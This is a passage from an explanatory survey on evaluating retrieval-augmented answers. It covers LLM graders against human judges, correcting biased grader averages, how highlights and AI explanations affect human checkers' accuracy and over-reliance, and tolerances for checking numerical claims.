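| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | +0.11 |
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.51 | 0.57 | +0.06 |
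| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 | +0.31 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 | +0.27 |

The human judges found the third and fourth of these about equally well supported, but the grader scored them 23 points apart, enough to give a developer choosing between them a clear preference. Nobody has published a second reading of these disagreements, so the judges could be wrong, as they often seem to have been in 2024. In either case, the grader's leniency depended on whose answers it was grading.

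The submission no-llm-refined ranked first in the table under both the judges and the grader, but it came last among the 20 submissions that people also checked for essential information.

### Why poor verdicts can produce good rankings

Take a grader that accepts 96% of supported answers and 40% of unsupported ones. As a detector of unsupported answers it is poor, since it misses two in five. The support rate it reports for a system is

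reported rate = 0.96 × true rate + 0.40 × (1 − true rate)

Three systems with true rates of 90%, 80% and 70% get reported rates of about 90%, 85% and 79%. The order is right, but the gaps have shrunk by almost half. A grader will preserve the order if it accepts supported answers more often than unsupported ones, its two acceptance rates are the same for every system, and there are enough answers for random errors to average out.

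Rankings at TREC were also fairly easy to get right because the submissions differed so much. In 2024, human judges gave the best submission a weighted precision of 0.79 and several others less than 0.2, and moderate grading errors can't reverse the order of submissions that far apart. The 45 submissions form 990 pairs, and a tau of 0.79 means that the judges and the grader ordered about nine in ten of those pairs the same way.

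When GPT-4o and the judges rank two submissions differently, the submissions usually have close scores. The judges gave eleven submissions scores between 0.50 and 0.60 on the questions they judged from scratch. GPT-4o ordered 42 of the 55 pairs among them the same way as the judges and 13 the opposite way, a tau of only about 0.53. Part of that disagreement may be noise in the human scores, since the judges made mistakes too. But a developer usually wants to compare two similar versions of one system, and the overall tau is a poor measure of how well a grader does that.

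(One outlier was probably not a difference of opinion at all. The submission webis-manual scored below 0.15 with the judges and at least 0.70 with GPT-4o. The published human scores cover fewer than two sentences per answer and GPT-4o's more than 12, so the two seem to have scored different amounts of text.)

Correlation can also hide specific failures. In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2025) wrote 144 unit tests, a idea borrowed from software engineering in which each small test checks one behaviour. There are 16 tests for each of nine questions. One question is how the orbits of Pluto and Neptune are related. One of its tests gives the grader a perfect answer. Another adds a true but superfluous sentence about the tilt of Pluto's axis, which should lower the relevance score but not change the faithfulness score.

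RAGAS, the claim-by-claim method from 2023, correlated well with human judgment in its creators' own tests, but with GPT-4 as the underlying model it failed many of the GroUSE tests. To pass a test, the automatic score had to be within 0.2 of the human average, a reasonable margin given that two annotators never differed by more than 0.125. A rival tool, DeepEval, defines faithfulness in much the same way but passed and failed different tests because its prompts were different. Muller and colleagues also found that some open models missed particular kinds of error even though their scores correlated strongly with GPT-4's. The tests show developers which mistakes a grader will let through, but they use deliberately chosen edge cases, so the failure rates don't show how often a grader errs on ordinary answers.

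### Smaller checks in 2026

Newer studies are much smaller than TREC's, and they don't suggest the problem has gone away. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (support from the university's documents) and correctness. GPT-5.4 then scored the same answers using the same rubric, the retrieved text and three worked examples.

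| | Agreement among the three people (alpha) | GPT-5.4 against the human median (weighted kappa) | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.894 | 0.400 | 28 of 39 |
| Correctness | 0.687 | 0.144 | 18 of 43 |

The kappas in this table give half credit when two scores are one step apart. With the same half credit, GPT-4o's kappa at TREC 2024 would be about 0.43, so a far newer model did no better here on groundedness. The texts and raters were different and 39 answers is a very small sample, so this doesn't show that graders have stopped improving. But careless raters can't explain the result this time, because the three people gave identical groundedness scores to 90% of the answers.

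The people and GPT-5.4 gave almost the same average groundedness scores, 1.63 and 1.67, even though 11 of the 39 individual scores differed. Comparing only the averages would have made the grader look nearly perfect.

Farinas and colleagues repeated the exercise with a higher-precision version of the chatbot's model, keeping the questions, the grader and its instructions the same. Kappa for groundedness barely changed (0.389), but kappa for correctness rose from 0.144 to 0.463. The researchers suggest that people and graders agree more easily about the correctness of better answers, but they can't isolate the cause because the two versions also ran on different services and partly different software. Whatever the cause, one kappa from 43 answers is weak evidence for trusting or rejecting a grader.

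A grader can look even better when almost every statement it checks is supported. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a version of RAGAS for the programming language R, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as grader. They compared its judgments with those of two annotators on 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

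| Source document | Annotators with each other: agreement | Annotators with each other: kappa | Grader with annotators: agreement | Grader with annotators: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 95.4% | 0.60 | 90.1% | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 95.4% | 0.62 | 93.1% | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 96.1% | 0.75 | 90.3% | 0.30 |

For the policy brief, the grader agreed with the annotators on 93% of statements, but kappa was about zero. Judging by the annotators' agreement and kappa with each other, each of them found only about 6% of the statements unsupported, so a program that approved every statement would have agreed with them about 94% of the time. The grader did flag some statements, but hardly ever the ones the annotators had flagged.

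Kappa falls when most statements get the same label, so Rehman and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which stays close to plain agreement even then and ranges from 0.89 to 0.93. AC1 suits the question of how often the grader's label will match a person's, while kappa comes closer to measuring whether the grader can tell good statements from bad. That ability matters more for a checker looking for unsupported claims, and people showed it on the same statements, where the annotators' own kappas were 0.60 to 0.75.

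### Grading with a reference answer

Graders do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules and the National Fire Agency's official replies. GPT-4o received a question, the official reply and a model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct and complete enough. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on answers GPT-4o had written itself and agreed with 88.3% of them, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74.

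This figure isn't comparable to TREC's 56% because it comes from a choice between two labels and concerns correctness. The grader wasn't given the law, so it couldn't have judged whether any source supported the answer.

A reference answer makes grading easier because someone has already searched the documents and found the answer they support. If a user asks when the last keeper left the Carrow Head lighthouse and the reference is "March 1988", the grader only has to compare two dates. The reference also shows which details matter, which removes much of the doubt about partial support. However, an expert has to write it in advance, so this method works for a fixed test but not for new questions from users.

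Grading against a reference answer can also cause errors. GPT-4o wrongly rejected answers in 10.8% of cases and wrongly accepted them in 0.9%. According to Chae and colleagues, most wrong rejections occurred when the official reply used as the reference was brief and the model's answer included more detail. The grader treated the reply as if it contained everything a correct answer could contain. The wrong acceptances were typically vague answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry. GPT-4o was too strict even though it was grading its own answers, so any bias in their favour must have been weaker than its tendency to follow the reference too closely.

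### Correcting a grader's average with a small human sample

A biased grader can still give a usable average if people measure the bias. They label a random sample of answers and count how often the grader accepts the ones they found supported and the ones they found unsupported. Suppose the two rates are 96% and 40%, and the grader reports that 85% of a system's answers are supported. Turning the earlier formula around gives

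true rate = (reported rate − 0.40) ÷ (0.96 − 0.40) = (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.80

The true rate is therefore about 80%. For 1,000 answers, the numbers look like this:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 771 | 79 | 850 |
| Grader rejects | 32 | 118 | 150 |
| Total | 804 | 196 | 1,000 |

The figures are rounded, so the first two columns are each off by one. The grader accepts 79 unsupported answers and rejects only 32 supported ones, so its average is too high. The correction fixes only the average. It doesn't identify the 79 wrongly accepted answers, so a user who reads one still sees the wrong verdict.

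A strict grader's scores need to be corrected upward. In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers that people found correct and 3% of those they found incorrect. It rated 62.1% of the answers correct, which the formula adjusts to 72.0%. This is bound to match the human figure because the two rates came from the same answers. The rates are useful for correcting scores on answers that nobody has checked. In the full test, GPT-4o scored 59.0% when it had all the relevant legal texts. If the same rates apply there, the corrected score is about 68%.

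The sample has to include enough unsupported answers, and a random sample from a good system contains few of them. Suppose people label 200 answers and find 160 supported and 40 unsupported. The estimate that the grader accepts 40% of unsupported answers then rests on 16 of those 40, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If the real rate were 25%, the corrected support rate in the example would be about 85%, and if it were 55%, about 73%. For a single system, the corrected rate may therefore be less precise than the plain average of the 200 human labels, which has a margin of only about 5.5 points.

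The correction saves work when one set of labels can be reused for many systems, or for the same system over many months. It also requires a grader that can, to some extent, tell supported answers from unsupported ones. If the grader accepts both at nearly the same rate, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done with the policy brief, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is meaningless.

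Reusing the labels is also risky because the acceptance rates can change with the system. In 2025, GPT-OSS 120B scored one submission about 6 points higher than the judges did and another about 31 points higher. If a team had used the grader's leniency on the first submission to correct the second submission's score, most of the gap would have remained. The team would have needed people to label some of the second submission's answers to discover this.

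## Whether highlighted passages make human checkers more accurate

Measuring or correcting a model grader requires human labels, which people are slow to produce. Highlighted passages would be valuable if they made checkers more accurate, and still useful if they only saved time. But they may save time by making checkers less careful.

"Highlighting" can mean two practices, which could easily have opposite effects. In the first, the judge has to mark the sentence each verdict is based on. Ines skimmed page 5 of the harbour trust's history, so she would have had to go back and find "The last keeper left in March 1988" before she could mark it. In the second, a person or a program marks the document before the judge opens it. Ines could then confirm the claim in seconds, but she could accept a wrong highlight just as quickly.

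### Judges who mark the passage themselves

In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate how relevant web pages were to search queries and to give a rationale, meaning the evidence behind the decision, with every rating. They reported that, across 10,000 judgments, experienced workers gave rationales in almost no extra time. The group's later article, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), repeats that result and also reports that the judgments became more reliable.

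It makes sense that pointing to the deciding sentence takes little extra time, since a judge who has read the page properly has already seen it. It adds much more work only for a judge who would otherwise have guessed.

These judges were rating relevance, though. Dozens of sentences may show that a page is relevant, while support for a claim may depend on a single sentence. Highlighting might therefore help even more with judging support, but this is a guess based on a different task.

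Rationales also help researchers understand disagreements like the one between Ines and Tom. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 crowd judgments on 5,000 document-topic pairs from TREC's 2014 web track and used the rationales to study why assessors disagree.

### Useful and misleading marks

Showing people a document that is already highlighted is riskier, because the highlights may be bad. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied the quality of the highlights in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. Some of their crowd workers read abstracts of scientific papers and decided whether a study involved adults over 60, or whether it involved technology for online social interaction. Others read Amazon reviews and decided whether the product was a book.

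The researchers first had other workers answer the same questions and highlight their reasons. Two researchers then sorted the 2,722 highlights by hand into those that were useful, those that were neutral, and those that could lead a reader to the wrong answer. In the main experiment, 1,337 workers saw texts in one of six versions: no highlights, several people's highlights merged into one, or useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts.

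Workers weren't significantly more accurate with useful highlights on every text than with no highlights. Median accuracy on the question about older adults rose from 67% to 78%, but workers varied so much that chance could explain the difference. Median accuracy stayed at 67% on the technology question and 94% on the reviews. The highlights saved time on two of the three questions. A typical decision about a review took 9.5 seconds instead of 15.6.

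Poor highlights reduced accuracy most when they were mixed with a few good ones. On the reviews, workers who saw useful highlights on a third of the texts were less accurate than every other group, including those with no highlights and those with no useful ones. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that people who see only useless highlights soon learn to ignore them. Someone who occasionally sees a useful one has a reason to keep looking. Users of any real highlighter have the same reason, because it also produces a mixture, though more of its highlights may be useful.

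A single misleading highlight can make checkers much less accurate. On the technology question, the workers' pooled answers had an F1 (here a measure of how well they matched the experts' labels) of 0.72 without highlights and up to 0.74 with good ones. On texts with misleading highlights, F1 was between 0.18 and 0.55. Some of that drop may come from the texts themselves, since an abstract that misled one reader may mislead another even without a highlight.

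Highlights saved more time when the work was more tedious. With long abstracts, six to a page, the median decision took 13.1 seconds with highlights and 23.4 without, and accuracy was 67% in both cases. But only 23% of the workers assigned to the plain version did the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to the highlighted one. Those who did it without highlights were probably more committed, so the comparison may understate the benefit of highlighting.

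Ramírez and colleagues also tested highlights chosen by three programs. Between 18% and 62% of these highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question. They did not significantly improve accuracy, and the workers' pooled answers were slightly worse than without highlights for every program on every question. One program, a question-answering model, returned a passage even when the text had nothing relevant, as the highlighter did in the Christmas ferry example. Current programs choose passages far better than these older ones, but the lesson about how bad highlights affect readers still applies when they choose badly.

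### Twelve people and a fixed source

Sorting abstracts by topic is easier than comparing an answer with its source. Radevski and colleagues had 12 participants do the harder task, judging whether an answer to a question was correct according to a source text. Each participant worked in all three settings, in a balanced order so that practice wouldn't favour one of them.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Average time per answer |
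|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 171.8 seconds |
| From a small model without special training | 77.3% | 163.4 seconds |
| From the same small model after SynQA training | 86.4% | 148.6 seconds |

As in the crowd experiments, checkers were less accurate with weak highlights than with none, but the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with 11 answers per person in each setting, or 132 in all. If that is right, checkers gave three more correct verdicts with good highlights than with none, and nine fewer with weak ones. A difference of three verdicts is too small to show that highlights improve accuracy, and Radevski and colleagues call for a larger study.

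Even good highlights reduced checking time by only 14% in this study, although highlights can cut the text behind a single fact from thousands of characters to about a hundred. Participants may have read the rest of the text anyway, or deciding what a passage means may take longer than proponents of highlighting assume. An earlier study by Slobodkin and colleagues, which Radevski and colleagues cite, found a much larger saving of up to half the fact-checking workload.

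### Highlights on wrong answers

Highlights may help people accept good answers but also make them accept bad ones, and an average over all answers can hide this serious problem. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports results for good and bad answers separately. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, which means prompting a language model to repeat the user's question with tags around the key facts, and then to write its reasoning with matching tags. The screen shows each matching pair in the same colour.

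The highlights therefore link an answer to the text of the question rather than to a retrieved document. The difference is slight for half of the test, because those questions come from DROP, a reading test in which each question includes a passage. The other half are arithmetic word problems.

Nguyen and colleagues chose 60 correct and 60 wrong answers and made a copy of each without highlights. Each of 63 students then judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per answer.

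| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when one would have judged better without it.

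Students accepted a wrong answer to a question about how many field goals Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter of a football match. The model highlighted a 46-yard and a 19-yard kick and answered "two", but it didn't highlight a 37-yard kick that ended the game. A student who checked the highlighted phrases against each other would have found that they matched. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts but multiplied them wrongly.

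These figures are uncertain because accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If those describe differences between students and the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce the 5.7-point gain on correct answers, but it is less likely to explain the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers.

The time limit probably made both differences look larger than they were. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect". The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have raised their accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones.

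### The break-even point

Half of the answers in this test were wrong, which is far more than most systems produce. Whether highlights raise overall accuracy depends on that share. If p is the proportion of answers that are correct, the study's figures give

accuracy with highlights = 84.48p + 54.83(1 − p)

accuracy without highlights = 78.82p + 72.21(1 − p)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a gain of 5.66p and a loss of 17.38(1 − p). They are equal when

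p = 17.38 ÷ (5.66 + 17.38) ≈ 0.754

Highlights raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. In the test, where half the answers were correct, they lowered it from 75.5% to 69.7%. Nguyen and colleagues used the same weighting to estimate the effect on 17 benchmarks and found an average gain of 3.3 points. On most of these benchmarks, most of the models they tested answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. On SpartQA, a harder test of spatial reasoning where the models answered 47% to 72% correctly, they estimated a loss of about 2 points.

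The estimate assumes that people judge wrong answers equally well whether they are common or rare. A checker who has just approved 30 good answers in a row may well be less alert for the next one. The break-even point also depends heavily on the gain on correct answers, which is uncertain. If the gain were half as large, the break-even point would be 86%, and if there were no gain, highlights would never improve overall accuracy.

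Overall accuracy isn't really what a checker is for, either. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 are correct:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 140 | 191 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 |
| Overall accuracy | 81.5% | 78.2% |

Someone who approved all 1,000 answers without reading them would be right 90% of the time, more often than either group. But people check answers to catch the 100 wrong ones, and the highlights let 17 more of those through while preventing 51 needless rejections. If a missed error is more than three times as bad as a needless rejection, the highlights do more harm than good even here. If it is ten times as bad, the share of correct answers at which the highlights break even rises from 75% to about 97%. A hospital checking answers about drug doses might weigh missed errors even more heavily.

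### Retrieved passages and written explanations

A model can also help a checker by explaining in its own words why a claim is true or false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with retrieved passages. Eighty people in five groups each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims were hard because they came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players.

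People with no help judged claims correctly 59% of the time. Ten Wikipedia passages with keywords highlighted raised that to 73%, and an explanation from ChatGPT raised it to 74%. Checking a claim took 1.0 minutes with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages, so on these figures alone the explanation looks like the better tool.

ChatGPT had reached the right conclusion on 78% of the claims. Splitting the results by whether it was right changes the picture:

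| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than chance. Adding the passages didn't reliably correct this, even though people shown both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read the passages. This suggests that an explanation can determine how people read the evidence shown with it.

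Asking ChatGPT to argue both that a claim was true and that it was false reduced people's over-reliance on it, but also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT had been right, because a language model can make a decent case for almost anything. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but invented the third-place ranking when arguing for it. Si and colleagues found that showing people both arguments had no significant advantage over showing them the passages.

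When a search looks for contrary evidence as well as support, showing checkers quotations for each side probably works better than showing them arguments, though Si and colleagues did not test this. The two sentences about dogs come directly from the ferry brochure, but the model wrote the two arguments about Torre, and one of them contained a made-up fact.

### Sending people the doubtful sentences

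The largest of these studies combines help for checkers with a rule about which items they should check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini models had given to real users. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers compared a fact-checking model with people recruited online who had no particular experience of fact-checking.

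Both the people and the model could search the web, and they judged whether a sentence was true, not whether a fixed source supported it. The results therefore apply only by analogy to judging whether a source supports an answer.

The model split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against them, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became final, and the model's confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached it. If 30 of 40 valid attempts gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 75%.

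Individual people were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes of several people were right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%. The model was right 87.7% of the time. Its confidence predicted its errors fairly well, so Jain and colleagues accepted its judgment when confidence was above 62% and sent the rest to people.

That left 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%, for people to judge. On these, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority human judgment was right 71.3% of the time. Together they got 89.3% of all the sentences right, slightly but significantly more than the model alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to score it, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

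This kind of routing works only if people's mistakes differ from the model's. If people, like the model, had been right on just 60% of the doubtful sentences, sending them those sentences would have cost money without improving accuracy. Routing also doesn't correct the mistakes the model makes when it is confident. The model was wrong on roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person saw.

### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

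Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the model's work to show people. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each judged the doubtful sentences. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One of those nine saw two complete cases for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
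|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, since the model was right on 60.5% of the sentences. (A chart caption in the paper puts accuracy without help at 69.3%, but the split results fit 67.3%.)

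Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right but caused heavy over-reliance when it was wrong. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure also over-relied on the model. The loss from showing a verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance, but this is only weak evidence that doing so is safe. At TREC, too, judges who could see GPT-4o's verdict agreed with it more often.

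People over-relied on the model despite warnings. A tutorial had asked them to be critical, and the screen displayed a notice that the information could be misleading and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect. In a further test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those without help did somewhat better on the sentences the model had got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it as before.

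Every kind of help, including the quotations, made people slower. In the other studies, help saved time because people would otherwise have read a long text or a long answer. In this study, they would otherwise have done a quick search or guessed, and the help gave them more to read. Jain and colleagues think people who saw quotations may also have opened the linked pages more often.

### What happened with practice

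Jain and colleagues repeated the test with quotations, using 264 people, to get enough judgments per sentence for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the model's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy for the full set, compared with 89.3% when people had no help and 87.7% for the model alone.

Only part of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% came from the quotations. The people without help had taken part in the first round, while the later experiment was open to everyone from earlier rounds, many of whom had practised by then. In a third round, possibly because of practice, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Their majority votes, combined with the model, reached 90.3%. This was half of the two-point improvement, and quotations added only another 0.2 points.

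Once people had practised, the more persuasive displays made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences. They were right on 74.1% of these sentences without help, but on only 70.0% when they saw the model's quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. They had become better than the model at judging these sentences, so when they deferred to it, they were more likely to give up a correct verdict.

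### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because their highlights differed in quality. Poor highlights lowered accuracy in the crowd experiments and apparently in SynQA's small test. But quality can't explain the students' results, because a highlight can mark a real and relevant fact even when the answer built on it is wrong.

Why the passages were chosen also seems to matter. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, and it highlighted the facts it had used. It missed Hartley's third field goal when counting, so it didn't highlight that goal either. Jain and colleagues' model looked for evidence on both sides, and people could read its quotations without knowing what it had concluded. That may be why the quotations did no harm when the model was wrong, though no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of selection.

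The share of wrong answers then decides whether a given kind of help pays. The break-even calculation works for any help that has one effect when the machine is right and another when it is wrong:

| Help, and what people had otherwise | Gain when machine is right | Loss when machine is wrong | Break-even share | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted answers instead of plain ones (Nguyen and colleagues) | 5.7 points | 17.4 points | 75% | 50% |
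| Explanations instead of passages (Si and colleagues) | 8 points | 19 points | 70% | 78% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts instead of no help (Jain and colleagues) | 15 points | 17 points | 53% | 60.5% |

"Right" and "wrong" refer to the machine's answer in the table's first row and to its verdict on a claim in the other two. In the study by Si and colleagues, checkers were about as accurate with explanations as with passages because ChatGPT was right slightly more often than the break-even share, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Quotations have no row because they did not lower accuracy when the model was wrong, so they help however often it is right.

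Routing makes this problem worse because a system that is right 88% of the time overall may be right on only 60% of the items it sends to human checkers. A display that was safe on ordinary items can then fall below its break-even share, so designers need to test it on the items that checkers will receive.

Practice can make highlights more or less useful. In the crowd experiments, workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they got further into the task, while workers without highlights did not. At Google DeepMind, practice removed the benefit of quotations. The crowd workers, who were sorting texts, had only a few pages to learn from and were probably learning when to trust the highlights. The fact-checkers came back over several rounds and got better at fact-checking itself, so the quotations helped them less. A team that tests highlights on new checkers should therefore repeat the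 test once those checkers have had some practice.

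## Whether numbers need a test of their own

Highlights can show a checker which numbers an answer uses, but not whether the calculation is correct. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where half the questions were arithmetic problems, students who saw highlights accepted more of the wrong answers. A grader that reads for meaning may also miss calculation errors, so some researchers want a separate test for numbers, while others see no need for one.

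On one view, a figure can be checked like any other claim. The "according to" test already allows arithmetic, and a grader that splits an answer into claims will check the ones with numbers along with the rest. The grader's prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) takes this approach. It lists wrong dates, statistics, quantities and percentages as one type of factual error, alongside others such as wrong locations and reversed causes, and tells the grader to accept minor differences in formatting. Neither rule sets a tolerance, so the grader has to decide whether "$413 million" is an acceptable way to write "$412.6 million" or a mistake.

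The other view is that figures go wrong in ways that a general reading tends to miss. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that checks financial answers. It sorts claims into six types and checks those that need arithmetic separately, because an ordinary entailment check isn't enough for them. For these claims, the system picks the implied formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result. Its F1 score on them, which combines precision and recall, is 90.2%.

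A separate test for numbers may mean a separate score or a separate method. A team can produce a separate score with any grader by separating its verdicts on numbers from the rest. A separate method means giving the figures to an ordinary program that looks them up and recalculates them. A team could adopt either one alone, and there is much more evidence about the method than about the score.

### Six ways a figure can be wrong

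Suppose the annual report of an invented company, Northmere Foods, gives revenue of $388.0 million in 2023 and $412.6 million in 2024. An answer based on it could get a figure wrong in at least six ways:

| Error | What the answer claims | What the report supports |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied value | Revenue was $421.6 million in 2024 | $412.6 million |
| Wrong unit or scale | Revenue was $412.6 billion in 2024 | $412.6 million |
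| Wrong period | Revenue was $388.0 million in 2024 | $388.0 million was the 2023 figure |
| Wrong subject | Profit was $412.6 million in 2024 | $412.6 million was revenue |
| Bad rounding | Revenue was about $412 million in 2024 | $413 million to the nearest million |
| Bad arithmetic on correct inputs | Revenue rose 6.0% in 2024 | 6.3% |

A program that only searched the report for matching digits would find the numbers in the second, third and fourth rows and pass all three claims. It would also reject a correct growth rate of 6.3%, because that figure doesn't appear in the report.

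Some models often get the scale of a number wrong. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid figures in the annual reports of 453 large US companies and had 16 models restore them from the tables and nearby text. Models repeatedly gave the right digits at the wrong scale, for example "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

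Zhang and colleagues scored the value and the unit (such as dollars or percent) separately as well as together. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the right value more often than Claude Sonnet 4 (97.8% against 95.8%) but gave the right unit less often (93.1% against 98.7%), so it came second overall (91.9% against 95.6%). A developer who saw only the overall scores might have tried to improve Gemini's arithmetic when its main problem was units.

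A figure can also be right while its citation is wrong. For example, 412.6 might appear in Northmere's revenue table and, by coincidence, in a note about purchases. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) tests a financial checking tool called Jev on this problem, and treats the number and its cited basis as separate things to assess.

### A growth rate with the wrong denominator

Someone asks how Northmere did in 2024, and a system answers:

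> Northmere's revenue rose 6.0% to $413 million in 2024. The company opened a factory in Ohio, closed its Belgian office and appointed a new chief executive.

The answer makes five claims, two of them numerical. Suppose the report supports all three claims in the second sentence. A natural tolerance for checking the figures is half a unit in the last digit that the answer states. The answer gives revenue to the nearest million dollars, so the figure may be off by up to $0.5 million. It is off by $0.4 million, so it passes.

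The answer gives the growth rate to a tenth of a percentage point, so it may be off by up to 0.05 points. The correct rate is

(412.6 − 388.0) ÷ 388.0 = 24.6 ÷ 388.0 ≈ 6.34%

The answer's 6.0% is off by 0.34 percentage points and fails the test. The model divided by the wrong year's revenue, since 24.6 ÷ 412.6 is about 5.96%, which rounds to 6.0%.

Suppose Ines checks the answer with a highlighter that marks $388.0 million and $412.6 million in the report. These are the right figures, and nothing else in the report would help her. She sees that revenue grew by about 25 million from about 400 million, thinks 6% sounds right, and accepts the claim. Highlighting the report can't expose the mistake, which was made in the calculation. A display that also showed the calculation, "24.6 ÷ 412.6", would give her a fair chance of noticing that it divides by the wrong year's revenue.

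The report supports four of the five claims, so general support is 80%. Only one of the two figures is right, so numerical correctness is 50%. The 80% assumes that the grader noticed the growth rate was wrong. If the grader missed the error, as Ines did, general support would be 100%. On the TREC scale, the first sentence would get partial support, which doesn't show that the error is in a figure.

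A separate score for numbers is useful if systems differ in where they make mistakes. Suppose two systems each make 100 claims, 40 of them numerical, and each gets 20 wrong. Both have 80% general support. If all of the first system's mistakes are in figures and none of the second's are, their numerical correctness is 50% and 100%, a difference that would matter to an accountant. But if systems that are accurate on other claims are nearly always accurate on figures too, the second score adds little. No published study appears to have scored general factuality and numerical correctness separately on the same cited answers, so it isn't clear which situation is typical.

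An answer may contain only a few figures or none, so a numerical score makes sense only as an average over many answers.

### Choosing a tolerance

The verdict on "$413 million" depended on the tolerance, and researchers have chosen very different ones. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, allow half a unit in the last digit reported in the company's filing, not in the answer. *FinGround* allows 0.5% either way. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which tests models on financial spreadsheets, tries a tolerance of 2.5% and then 5%, because its reference values are rounded.

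*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) lets whoever runs the system or supplies the data choose how closely a figure must match its source. The four kinds of rule accept an exact match, a match after rounding, a match under another name for the same scale (such as "K" for thousand), or a figure within a margin if the text includes a word like "about". A rule for drug doses might require an exact match, while one for economic growth might allow rounding to one decimal place.

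Applied to Northmere, the rules give different results:

| Tolerance | "$413 million" (report: 412.6) | "6.0%" (recalculated: 6.34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the last digit in the answer | Pass | Fail |
| Half the last digit in the source | Fail, since the limit is $0.05 million | Fail, if growth is reported to one decimal |
| Within 0.5% of the correct value | Pass | Fail |
| Within 5% of the correct value | Pass | Fail, but passes if the reference is rounded to 6.3% |
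| Equal after rounding both to whole numbers | Pass | Pass |

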